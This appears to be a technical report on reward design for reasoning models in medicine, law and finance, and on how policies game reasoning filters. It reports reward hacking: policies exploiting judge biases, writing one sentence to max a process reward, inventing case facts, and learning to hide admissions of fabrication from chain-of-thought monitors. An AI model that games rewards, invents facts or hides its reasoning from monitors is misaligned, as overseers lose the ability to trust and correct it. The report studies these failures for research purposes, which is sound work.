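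Medical rubrics can reward documentation over care. One of FaithMed's criteria requires the model to name a tempting hypothesis, find evidence against it and abandon it. A model that recognises the disease immediately fails this criterion unless it invents a wrong first hypothesis. Similarly, a hospital that rewarded notes about allergy checks could get more notes without more checks. The credit in Murphy and Saenz's method is harder to fake because the model has to request the information, though it can still request too much.

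A reference argument can also penalise a sound but unusual diagnosis. MedCEG's graph represents one explanation, so a doctor who reached the same diagnosis from different findings would match fewer of its statements. Mu and colleagues checked 1,000 of their explanations against the original case reports and found that they contained 82% of the key evidence on average. A response that added the missing evidence would get no extra reward, and one that relied on it instead of the graph's evidence would score lower. If the case supports more than one diagnosis, a defensible alternative would also miss the reward for the correct answer.

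Looking up sources helps only if the sources are adequate. Med-TIV's collection may lack recent findings, regional guidelines and advice on rare diseases, so the verifier could reject a sound decision or approve an outdated one. FaithMed partly addresses this with a criterion for whether the evidence applies to the patient. But its procedure for refining the rubric removes criteria that fewer than 5% of the sample responses met. An important safety check could be removed because the model that wrote those samples rarely performed it, unless the medical expert restored it.

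A guideline may also rest on trials that excluded pregnant women or very old patients. A policy could then receive a full score for following advice that nobody has tested on patients like the one being treated. Outcomes from such patients could show whether the advice works for them, but only if the trainer can separate the treatment's effects from the doctors' reasons for choosing it.

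## Training on court decisions in law

Courts usually publish reasons for their decisions, so developers can compare a model's reasoning with the court's. But for most legal models trained so far, developers have treated the court's decision as the correct answer, and some of the reasoning scores also come from past decisions. Training on these scores can make a model better at predicting court decisions without making its legal arguments sounder.

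### What a court decision records

A judgment is one court's decision in one dispute, and a higher court may later reverse it. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes an American case about whether a dredge, a floating machine that digs up the seabed, was legally a vessel. In 1992, a federal appeals court had ruled that a similar construction platform was not a vessel. The appeals court in the dredge case treated this ruling as settling the question, but in 2005 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court and held that the dredge was a vessel. Training on the appeals court's decision would have rewarded the wrong answer.

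A dataset may also leave out reversals on appeal. Shi and colleagues excluded Hong Kong's two highest appeal courts from the training data for LegalReasoner because those courts' judgments often abbreviate the case descriptions. A trial ruling that one of these courts overturned could therefore remain in the data as a correct answer. Different judges may also give two defendants different sentences for the same conduct, and each sentence then counts as the correct answer for its case.

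Courts decide only the disputes that the parties neither settle nor drop. Suppose that, of 1,000 claims, 700 are clearly strong, 200 are clearly weak and 100 are doubtful. Defendants settle 90% of the strong claims, claimants drop 90% of the weak ones, and all the doubtful ones go to court. The court then decides 70 strong claims, 20 weak and 100 doubtful. Doubtful claims are a tenth of the disputes but more than half of the judgments, so the training data overrepresents cases where a sound argument is least certain to win.

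The facts in these datasets usually come from the judgments too, so a lawyer advising a client before trial would not have such a summary. A judge may also emphasise the facts that support the ruling. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 use the court's reasoning and judgment to expand the facts until they were sufficient to reach the court's decision. GPT-4 and legal experts then checked that the facts did not give away the result.

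### Predicting a court and arguing a case

A filter for sound legal reasoning helps a model write legal briefs, which need arguments that the law supports. But it can make the model worse at predicting what a court will do, and a client deciding whether to settle needs a prediction that includes any mistakes the court is likely to make.

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a valid defence 60% of the time. A response that applies the law correctly and predicts that the defence will succeed matches the verdict in 40% of cases, while one that gives a bad legal reason for rejecting the defence matches it in 60%. If the reward depends only on matching the verdict, J is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, and training teaches the model to give the bad reason.

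The filter from the earlier worked example passes 80% of sound responses and 40% of unsound ones. Adding it here changes J to 0.40 × 0.80 − 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.08, so the policy learns to argue the defence correctly. But its predictions of this judge's rulings are then right 40% of the time instead of 60%. A developer who wants both correct arguments and accurate predictions could ask the model for a legal argument and a separate forecast, and apply the filter only to the argument.

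### How JPO rewards a criminal judgment

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained models to predict Chinese criminal judgments. The model reads the facts of a case and writes four steps, covering the key facts, the relevant articles of the criminal law, the charge and the sentence. It then lists its final articles, charge and sentence. After supervised training on about 240,000 cases, the researchers used reinforcement learning on about 9,700, with the reward

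$$R = 0.75\,R_{\text{legal}} + 0.0625\,R_{\text{structure}} + 0.1875\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

The legal reward is a weighted sum of scores for format, articles, charges and sentence. The format score checks that the response follows the required layout. If Â is the set of articles the model lists and A is the set the court applied, the article score is

$$R_{\text{article}} = \frac{|\hat A \cap A|}{|\hat A|} \times \frac{|\hat A \cap A|}{|A|}$$

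This multiplies the share of the model's articles that the court applied by the share of the court's articles that the model found. Suppose the court applied Article 234, on intentional injury, and Article 67, on voluntary surrender:

| Articles the model lists | Share of its articles that are right | Share of the court's articles found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 and 67 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 234, 67 and an irrelevant one | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
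| 234 only | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 234 and an irrelevant one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |

Charges use the same formula. If the court's sentence is S and the model's is Ŝ, the sentence score is

$$R_{\text{sentence}} = \exp\left(-3\,\frac{|\hat S - S|}{S}\right)$$

When judges disagree, this formula on its own can favour a policy that imitates the lenient ones, because it divides the error by the actual sentence and so penalises the same error more when the sentence is short. Suppose half of all judges would give 8 months for an offence and half would give 16. On average, predicting 8 months scores 0.61, predicting 16 scores 0.52 and predicting 12 scores only 0.35.

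The structure reward gives credit for including each of the four steps, with more for longer steps up to a limit. The consistency reward averages three checks:

- how probable the listed articles are, given the words in the case facts, according to a simple statistical model trained on past cases
- how closely a table based on past cases links the articles to the charge
- how typical the sentence is for that charge in past cases.

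None of these checks depends on the content of the argument, so a response with the right final answers would not be penalized for four long steps that made no sense.

In one of the paper's examples, a man broke his neighbour's leg by pushing him during a dispute over drainage pipes. The model started with a sentence of about a year, then reduced it to 10 months on the grounds that the defendant had surrendered voluntarily, but the case facts printed with the example mention no surrender. The response scored 1 for the article, 1 for the charge and 0.61 for the sentence, because the court had given 12 months. If the court had given 10 months, the response would have received full marks on all three, even though its reasoning relied on an apparently invented fact.

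Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards do not fully capture why particular facts meet a statute's requirements, or why a similar charge does not apply. These are central questions in many criminal cases.

The method improved predictions. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average sentence score was 0.391 after supervised training, 0.454 after reinforcement learning on outcomes alone and 0.536 with the full method. Removing the consistency reward from the full method lowered the score to 0.481. This reward may have helped simply by training the model to follow what courts usually do, since its checks rely on statistics from past cases.

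Other tests provide some evidence of better reasoning. Three legal experts, who did not know which model had written each response, rated the steps in 800 cases. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they rated 77% of the charge steps satisfactory after the full training, compared with 59% after supervised training alone. Some of this improvement may come from more accurate charges rather than better arguments for them.

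Legal collaborators also changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of a drug, in each of 500 cases. The model's answer changed in the legally expected direction in 61% of cases after supervised training and 83% after the full method. But this result depended on the worked examples that the model had first learned to imitate, which a larger model had written with access to the court's judgment. When the larger model's instructions allowed it to reason backwards from the judgment, the final rate was only 60%, so the reward alone did not make the trained model respond reliably to decisive facts.

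### Other scores for legal reasoning

In *Unilaw-R1*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a language model to judge the reasoning itself. They trained on multiple-choice questions about Chinese law instead of court decisions. The judge compares the reasoning with the standard answer and scores it 0, 1 or 2. Its instructions are to check whether the response applies a rule to the facts to reach a conclusion, considers every option and cites laws accurately.

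The reward is 0.9 for a correct answer, 0.1 for the right format and up to 0.2 for reasoning, which a judge model scores. A correct answer in the right format gets 1.0 even with the worst reasoning score, while a wrong answer gets at most 0.3. Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on three legal benchmarks from 48.0% to 50.4%. Only a graph isolates the judge's effect, and it shows accuracy rising faster and further with the judge than without it. Cai and colleagues used the same model as the judge and as the starting point for the policy, so the two may make the same legal errors.

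Shi and colleagues use their step verifier to correct LegalReasoner while it works on a case, not as a training reward. They trained the verifier on the labels described earlier, which rely on the case facts and the court's judgment. When a step scores below 0.5, the system identifies the type of error and tries to correct it, for example by looking up the statute again.

This raised agreement with Hong Kong courts on whether a claim should succeed from 74.49% to 80.27%. Replacing the trained verifier with a general language-model judge gave 78.40%, so about two thirds of the gain came from having any reasonable check and correction. Agreement with the courts doesn't show how often the system's legal arguments were sound.

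Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, score reasoning by how much it increases the model's confidence in its answer. Their reward, apart from a format score, is

$$R_{\text{info}} = R_{\text{legal}} \times \sigma(0.2\,\Delta Q)$$

R_legal measures whether the final answer is right. ΔQ is the average raw score (logit) that the model gives the answer's tokens with its reasoning in context, minus the average without it. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Reasoning that leaves the average unchanged receives half of R_legal, while a ΔQ of 5 receives 73% and a ΔQ of −5 receives 27%.

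With a 14-billion-parameter model, adding this factor raised the average over five legal tasks from 70.48 to 73.45. Sentencing accuracy rose from 56.2% to 67.1%, which accounts for about three quarters of the average gain. But the confidence score isn't checked against anything outside the model, so it lacks the independent knowledge a filter needs. If the model invents a surrender, that could make it more confident in a short prison sentence, just as a real surrender could.

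Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) had less success in *ReGal* with a reward for the verdict alone. They trained Llama-2-7B to predict whether India's Supreme Court would accept an appeal and to explain why. A separate classifier gave the model 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the explanation. The model performed worse than supervised models and GPT-3.5.

Nigam and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward model and the complexity of legal language. The records already contained the verdicts, so comparing against them directly could have avoided the classifier's errors. The test set was evenly split between accepted and rejected appeals, so guessing would be right half the time. Because Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, the result is weak evidence about how newer models would perform.

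### Formally verified law as a reward

Heydari and Leowald propose a reward that does not depend on court decisions. A language model would translate statutes and precedents into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for law. A small program called the kernel would then check the translation. It could confirm that every input produces a result, that no two rules conflict and that certain constraints always hold, such as a tax bill never being negative. A well-formed translation would earn full credit if it passed a set of tests and partial credit if it failed them. Any other translation would earn zero.

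Heydari and Leowald describe how training with GRPO would work but have not trained or benchmarked a system. They cite some encouraging evidence. Writing the rules for French family benefits in Catala exposed an error in the official software. In another project, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala code that was syntactically valid 88.8% of the time, though valid code can still contain the wrong rule.

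Like other formal checkers, the kernel can certify that a conclusion follows from the translated rules, but not that the translation matches the law. Under German law, for example, a period triggered by an event begins the next day, but a period that begins on a named date includes that date. A one-week period beginning on a Wednesday therefore ends on the following Tuesday. If the translation omits the rule for named dates, the program will give Wednesday instead. The kernel could still prove that the deadline never falls before the period starts, but a lawyer who relied on the program would file a day late. A test based on a worked example from a legal commentary might catch the mistake.

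Many legal questions also require judgment. US courts weigh five factors when deciding whether an activity affects commerce between states enough for Congress to regulate it. The kernel could check that an argument covers all five in the right order, but a language model would still decide questions such as whether the activity is economic. Heydari and Leowald argue that a model could not game the reward in the relevant sense, because the kernel rejects anything it cannot certify. But the kernel certifies only the properties it checks, so a complete, well-ordered argument could still pass with a poor judgment on every factor.

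### Past disparities and new arguments

Kang et al. and Shi et al. warn that court records can contain historical biases. Suppose courts have usually given migrant workers 12 months for an offence and local residents 9 months for the same conduct. If the case facts reveal that the defendant is a migrant worker, predicting 12 months scores 1 under JPO's sentence formula and predicting 9 months scores 0.47, so the policy learns the disparity. The consistency reward would not correct it, because past sentences also determine what counts as typical.

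Disparities in charging are even harder to detect. If prosecutors choose a more serious charge for one group, the articles, charge and sentence can all be consistent with one another. A judge reading one response at a time may find a legally valid argument for each defendant's treatment. The unfairness shows only when someone compares similar cases.

Scores can also reward the form of a legal argument. JPO rewards steps that are long enough, Unilaw-R1's judge checks for the full names of laws, and the proposed kernel would check that every factor appears. A model could learn to satisfy these checks without getting better at deciding whether the facts meet a statute's requirements.

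Training on past decisions can also discourage arguments that would change the law. Lower courts usually have to follow precedent, so an argument for overturning it will lose there and earn no reward, however good it is. Excluding appeal courts from the data removes many of the cases in which such an argument could win. A reasoning filter may make this worse if it checks for consistency with precedent, which was one of the criteria Cai and colleagues used to select reasoning examples for Unilaw-R1. In the dredge case, a filter that required agreement with the 1992 ruling would have rejected the position that won in the Supreme Court. A better rubric would separate responses that overlook a precedent from those that acknowledge it and argue that a higher court should overturn it.

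## How a model learns to satisfy the filter without reasoning better

Training reinforces the responses that pass the filter, including unsound ones that pass because of their style. A legal model can therefore learn to write longer steps for a higher score without learning that a filter exists.

### How training changes what the filter grades

Suppose a policy writes 1,200 responses, of which 600 are sound. Of the 600 unsound responses, 500 have obvious faults and 100 are polished, meaning they have the style of good analysis without the substance. The filter passes 80% of the sound responses, 30% of the obviously faulty ones and 90% of the polished ones (all invented rates). It therefore passes 240 of the unsound responses, or 40%, as in the earlier worked example.

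The developer now trains the policy to imitate the responses that pass, and repeats this for several rounds. If the policy reproduces the passing mixture exactly each time, the shares change as follows:

| Rounds | Sound | Obviously faulty | Polished but unsound | Unsound responses that pass | All responses that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 42% | 8% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 78% | 3% | 19% | 81% | 80% |
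| 10 | 65% | 0% | 35% | 90% | 84% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 64% | 90% | 86% |

At first, training removes the obvious faults and raises the share of sound responses. But the polished responses pass slightly more often than the sound ones, so once the obvious faults are gone, every further round makes the policy worse. The overall pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that figure would think the policy was steadily improving.

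The unchanged filter would still pass 80% of the sound responses and 40% of the unsound ones in the original 1,200, but the policy no longer writes responses like those. GRPO adds to this shift. When only sound responses and polished unsound ones remain, the filter's J is 0.80 − 0.90, or −0.10.

Requiring a successful outcome as well can prevent this. With the earlier success rates of 55% for sound responses and 45% for polished ones, sound responses earn the reward 44% of the time and polished ones 40.5%, so sound responses keep becoming more common. This no longer holds once polished responses pass the filter more than about 98% of the time.

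The accuracy measured before training may also be an overestimate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its prompt until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a 15-item subset. It agreed with them on 51.9% of the full 54-item set.

### Training against a process reward model

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With Skywork, a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the policy never solved more than about 4% of the problems.

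To see how much of the gain came from style, they rephrased the trained model's answers to 2025 competition problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained model's answers, 0.641 for the trained model's, and 0.472 for the rephrased versions. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

The remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning. Rephrasing the answers didn't remove it, but the policy still failed nearly all of the problems it trained on. The 43% is also uncertain, because the comparison doesn't include rephrased answers from the untrained model. In separate tests, rephrasing changed average scores by only 0.01 to 0.02, but those tests used two larger PRMs.

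With one of those larger PRMs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one introductory sentence and stop. This earned the maximum reward because the PRM looks for the first wrong step, and a response with no mathematical claims has none.

The Qwen PRM was vulnerable to a policy that learned to say nothing, even though it had resisted another kind of attack. Tiwari and colleagues had also searched directly for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string raised the small Skywork PRM's average score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924, but the Qwen PRM's average fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

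The experiment made exploitation unusually likely because the reward ignored final answers and AIME problems were so hard for the small model that it produced almost no sound solutions to reinforce. PROF avoids part of this problem by keeping the outcome as the reward. The blended reward that Ye and colleagues compared with PROF still encouraged padding.

### Which weaknesses a policy finds

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built weaknesses into a judge so that they could tell when the policy began exploiting them. One judge scored each response against a rubric. A second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained particular words, a particular tone, self-praise or a particular layout. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the total and tracked the two parts separately.

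They tested each weakness on medical questions and on general instructions, which made eight settings. The policy exploited the weakness in six of them:

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
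| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both, and a lower value means it was more common in poor ones. In both tasks, the policy exploited features with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality also reinforces features that often accompany good work. With three features per task, the chance of a perfect match in both tasks would be 1 in 36. The order in which the policy exploited the features stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

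Careful analysts tend to quote figures and list risks, so a reasoning filter's judge can reasonably treat these features as signs of sound reasoning. But they may be the first features a policy exploits.

On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without any bonus raised this to 47.4. The models that exploited the word and tone bonuses scored 44.4 and 43.2, while the one that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1.

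In the two settings without exploitation, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely to learn that it earned a bonus. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) provides similar evidence. In one test, a policy began exploiting a deliberately faulty judge at step 150, after the judge had wrongly accepted about 300 samples. Another policy, which the researchers had not primed to produce the pattern, wrote it only five times in 76,800 samples and never exploited it. In controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the damage also depended partly on how often the policy produced the trigger at the start. A policy that has not found a weakness may still find it after longer training, and another policy may find it too.

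### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see

A filter can also become less accurate without being exploited. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the result mentioned earlier and cited by Gupta and Joshi, in which the share of wrong answers that a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17%.

Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models answer about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The same models then judged the solutions without seeing an answer key. As the models writing the solutions became stronger, the judges caught far fewer of their mistakes but accepted only slightly more of their correct answers. When the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o sometimes offered no advantage as a judge over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

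A successful filter could cause a similar decline. It removes the mistakes it detects, so the ones it misses make up a growing share of those that remain, as in the first three rounds of the worked example. But Zhou and colleagues didn't train any model against the judges, so their results don't show how much of a filter's decline during reinforcement learning would come from exploitation. The medical rubric experiments provide more direct evidence, because a weak judge gave credit wrongly more often as the policy trained.

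### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

A filter that judges every argument correctly can still fail if the argument had little effect on the decision. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures to study this.

The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens and force the model to answer. Let p_k be the probability it then gives to its original answer, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

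$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a model already gives "buy" a probability of 0.90 when it has written almost nothing, and 0.95 when it has finished. The divergence at that early point is about 0.005, using natural logarithms. If the probability had risen from 0.25 to 0.95, the divergence would be about 0.29. A CIR close to zero means that the model had effectively decided before it wrote its reasons.

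The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning is clear enough to lead someone else to an answer. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, which answers once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient, since reasoning can pass with some of its steps missing.

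Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18. Only the tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points reliably improved on both measures. On a matrix rearrangement task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results.

They then trained models to answer directly, without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote out their reasoning were about 5 points less accurate on average than those that answered directly. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. So the reasoning on the first group of tasks was mostly unnecessary for accuracy.

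These are small models solving puzzles, and a larger model that needs many steps to reach an answer may depend more on what it writes. But deciding to buy a stock takes few steps, and a model could easily do it before writing any analysis.

A filter that reads only the text can't detect whether a model used an argument to decide or added it afterwards, because it must give identical responses the same score. The filter's J between these two cases is zero, however good the judge is. This could explain why Trade-R1's scaled reward greatly improved the reasoning scores in China but hardly changed the returns. The policy may have learned to write better explanations for similar choices. But the results would look the same if better analysis didn't help predict returns over those four months.

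Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. One was to train the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. They tried this on eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been close to zero. Using 64 examples raised CIR from about 0.05 to about 0.4 and SR from less than 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy rose from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples.

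The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Rewarding either measure generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also used a stricter version that removes such restatements. The improvement remained.

A developer could use CIR alongside a reasoning filter, because it is based on the policy's own probabilities, which a judge doesn't have. But CIR can't replace the filter. If a model invents a takeover and then decides to buy because of it, the reasoning has a high CIR but is still unsound.

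### What filtering costs in oversight

The reasoning a model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, can also reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that as the company scaled up reinforcement learning, its agents found more complex ways of cheating that were harder to detect. The paper proposes reading the chain of thought to catch them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI now measures this during training and before deployment.

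A reasoning filter can reduce monitorability. Suppose four rollouts all decide to buy a stock that then rises:

| Rollout | Passes the filter | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the filings | Yes | +1 |
| Invents a takeover and admits in its reasoning that no document mentions one | No | −1 |
| Invents a takeover clumsily | No | −1 |
| Invents a takeover convincingly | Yes | +1 |

The update discourages two of the inventions, reinforces the convincing one, and makes the admission less likely. A monitor that relied on such admissions would detect fewer of them, even if the policy invented takeovers as often as before. OpenAI found that training a model not to mention cheating in its reasoning does not solve the problem.

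How much the filter harms oversight depends on how it detects the fault. A program that searches the documents for the takeover would reject all three inventions, so hiding the admission would not increase the policy's reward. A judge that mainly reacts to how the reasoning sounds creates an incentive to hide it. Checking claims against outside evidence should therefore harm oversight less than scoring the reasoning for general quality.

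Some developers try to keep the chain of thought away from the reward altogether, but this is difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several failures. In one, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure alone doesn't show that these models learned to hide anything.

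A filter changes a policy's reasoning by reinforcing some versions over others, so the policy doesn't need to control its reasoning deliberately. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported tests in which researchers told models to change their reasoning in some way, such as by avoiding a certain word. Most of the models managed this less than 10% of the time, and RLVR reduced the rate by more than a factor of ten. These results are some evidence that training on outcomes alone leaves the chain of thought hard to disguise, but they offer little reassurance about a model trained against a filter.

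Leaving the reasoning alone also has a drawback. When Yu and colleagues trained only on outcomes, the reasoning on some tasks became too vague for another model to follow, and so of little use to a monitor. Their first remedy, teaching clear reasoning from examples and then using only outcomes during reinforcement learning, may be a good compromise because the policy never learns which arguments satisfy a judge. However, outcome training could still erode the habits it learned from the examples.

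How much the loss matters also depends on the model. An agent that can run programs and use the internet may do harm that its final answer doesn't reveal. A small model that only recommends stocks has fewer ways to misbehave, and someone can check its recommendations before acting on them. Its developer might reasonably accept less revealing reasoning in exchange for fewer invented facts.

### Scoring a separate justification

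A developer can also ask the policy to think first and then write a separate justification for its decision. The filter reads the justification and the source documents but not the chain of thought. It can still check the justification's facts and logic, and whether the justification supports the decision. An investor, doctor or lawyer would need a written justification anyway.

This doesn't completely isolate the chain of thought. Under ordinary GRPO, a high score for the justification also reinforces the thinking that came before it. The developer could apply the filter's part of the advantage only to the justification, much as FaithMed scores steps separately. Even then, the same parameters produce both texts, so habits learned in one could carry over to the other.

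The justification is also weaker evidence of how the model decided. In tests that The Decoder reported, models followed instructions about their final output between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time, far more often than they followed instructions about their reasoning. A policy could therefore learn to write a justification that satisfies the judge while deciding for other reasons.

Keeping the chain of thought separate from the justification does allow a monitor to compare them. If the model writes in its chain of thought that no document mentions a takeover, then cites a takeover in its justification, the monitor can flag the response for a person to examine. The result of this comparison must not affect the reward, or the policy will learn to make the two texts agree, which it can do by leaving the doubt out of its chain of thought.

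## How to test whether a filter is working

A rising pass rate can mean that the policy reasons better or that it has learned to produce whatever the judge approves. To tell which, a developer needs comparison runs to measure how much of an improvement the filter caused, and some expert labels to check whether the filter still identifies sound reasoning.

### Five runs to compare

Suppose a developer has trained a model with the combined reward, which requires a decision to succeed and its reasoning to pass the filter. The developer can find out where any improvement came from by doing four more runs that change only the reward. The table gives each run's J in the earlier worked example, where half the decisions are sound. Sound decisions succeed 55% of the time and pass the filter 80% of the time, while unsound ones succeed 45% of the time and pass 40% of the time.

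| Run | What earns the reward | J | What it means if this run does as well as the combined one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | A success that passes the filter | 0.26 | – |
| Outcome only | Any success | 0.10 | The filter isn't helping |
| Filter only | Any pass | 0.40 | The outcomes aren't helping |
| Random filter | A success that survives a random cut | 0.06 | The gain comes from discarding responses, not from judging them |
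| Shuffled outcomes | A pass, if another decision succeeded | 0.20 | The model is learning only the judge's opinion |

The random filter passes 60% of responses, the same share as the real one. To shuffle the outcomes, the developer gives each decision the result of another decision chosen at random. Successes are then as common as before but unrelated to the decisions. With GRPO, shuffling among the rollouts for one prompt is best because each group keeps its number of successes. The shuffled run is the author's own proposal.

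The last two runs measure separately the two parts of the combined signal that the earlier formula identified, 0.06 from the outcomes and 0.20 from the judge. (They add up to exactly 0.26 only when half the decisions are sound.)

The filter-only run has the highest J, so it should lead early in training. If it later falls behind the combined run, the policy has probably begun to exploit the judge, and the outcomes in the combined run are limiting the damage. Comparing the runs only at one early step would miss this.

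The developer should repeat each run several times. In the worked example, GRPO would at first learn only about 30% faster from the combined reward than from the shuffled one, and chance differences between two runs could easily hide that.

For Trade-R1, Sun and colleagues trained the outcome-only and combined versions five times each but did not run the other three. The filter raised reasoning scores but hardly changed returns in China. A filter-only or shuffled run would show whether the model learned anything from market returns that it did not learn from the judge.

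Ye and colleagues tested PROF by comparing training on outcomes only, training on outcomes combined with the filter, and training with a random filter. The random filter did only slightly better than outcomes only. Their main experiments don't include a filter-only run or a shuffled run, but these omissions matter less in mathematics, where correct answers clearly carry information.

### Measuring the filter's pass rates

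To estimate how often the filter passes sound and unsound responses, the developer takes a random sample of the policy's own outputs and asks experts to label each one as sound or unsound. The experts should not see the filter's result or the outcome, since either could influence their labels. The developer then counts how many responses of each kind passed.

Suppose the sample contains 100 sound responses, of which 80 pass, and 100 unsound ones, of which 40 pass. The estimated J is 0.40, and its standard error is

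$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100} + \frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100}} = \sqrt{0.0016 + 0.0024} \approx 0.063$$

The 95% intervals are about 0.72 to 0.88 for the sound pass rate, 0.30 to 0.50 for the unsound pass rate and 0.28 to 0.52 for J. These intervals are narrow enough to show the filter is better than chance, but halving their width would take four times as many labels.

A change in J is harder to measure than J itself. If the developer labels another 200 responses at the end of training, the standard error of the change is about 0.09. A fall from 0.40 to 0.25 could therefore be due to chance, and only a fall of about 0.18 or more would be distinguishable from it.

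The same sample can test the combined reward directly. If 44 of the sound decisions and 18 of the unsound ones succeed and also pass the filter, the combined J is 0.26, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.38. This count doesn't assume that the filter's errors are independent of luck, so it would detect a judge that had learned the outcomes. The decisions must concern different events, though, because a hundred decisions about five stocks provide much less information about luck than a hundred decisions about a hundred stocks.

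The sample provides little evidence about the outcomes alone. Success rates of 55% and 45% give a J of 0.10, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.24. A developer could therefore know that the filter works without knowing whether sound decisions succeed more often in the market.

Expert mistakes also affect the estimate. If experts mislabel a random 10% of the responses in the example, the measured J falls from 0.40 to about 0.32. If the same polished writing misleads both the experts and the judge, the measured J will be too high. Having two experts label some responses independently would show how often they disagree, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes they both make.

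The second sample must come from the trained policy, because a filter that performs well on responses from before training may fail on those from after it. The sample may also need to be larger. If only a fifth of the policy's responses are sound, finding 100 sound ones takes about 500 labels.

### Training on majority votes

Expert labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to train with few or none. One common method that needs no labels is majority voting, described earlier, which treats a model's most frequent answer as correct.

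*Label-free steering* (2026) gives the condition under which the vote is reliable. If there are K possible answers and the right one is more probable than any other by a margin Δ, the chance that G rollouts elect a wrong answer is at most

$$(K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}$$

With four possible answers and a margin of 0.2, the limit falls from 83% with 64 rollouts to 2% with 256. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, more rollouts make the wrong label more likely.

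Training then strengthens whatever the model already favoured. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive this for a reward with a KL penalty of strength β. If the majority answer has probability p, the best policy for that reward raises it to

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three rounds, whether or not it is right, though a real update moves only part of the way each time. A test on 25 separate mathematics problems used a related reward based on the model's confidence. Training changed whether the model's main answer was right on just three of them, and only made the model more confident on the other 22.

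When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on a large set of problems, rewards based on majority votes at first worked as well as rewards based on true answers. The voting reward then kept rising while accuracy fell. Adjusting the settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps. On small datasets, training could avoid collapse.

Gupta and Joshi explain part of the early success with an experiment in which only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem usually differ from one another, so few of them match a wrong majority label, and the rest correctly receive no reward. But a decision to buy or decline has only two options, so a wrong label reverses every reward in the group.

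### Adding a few trusted checks

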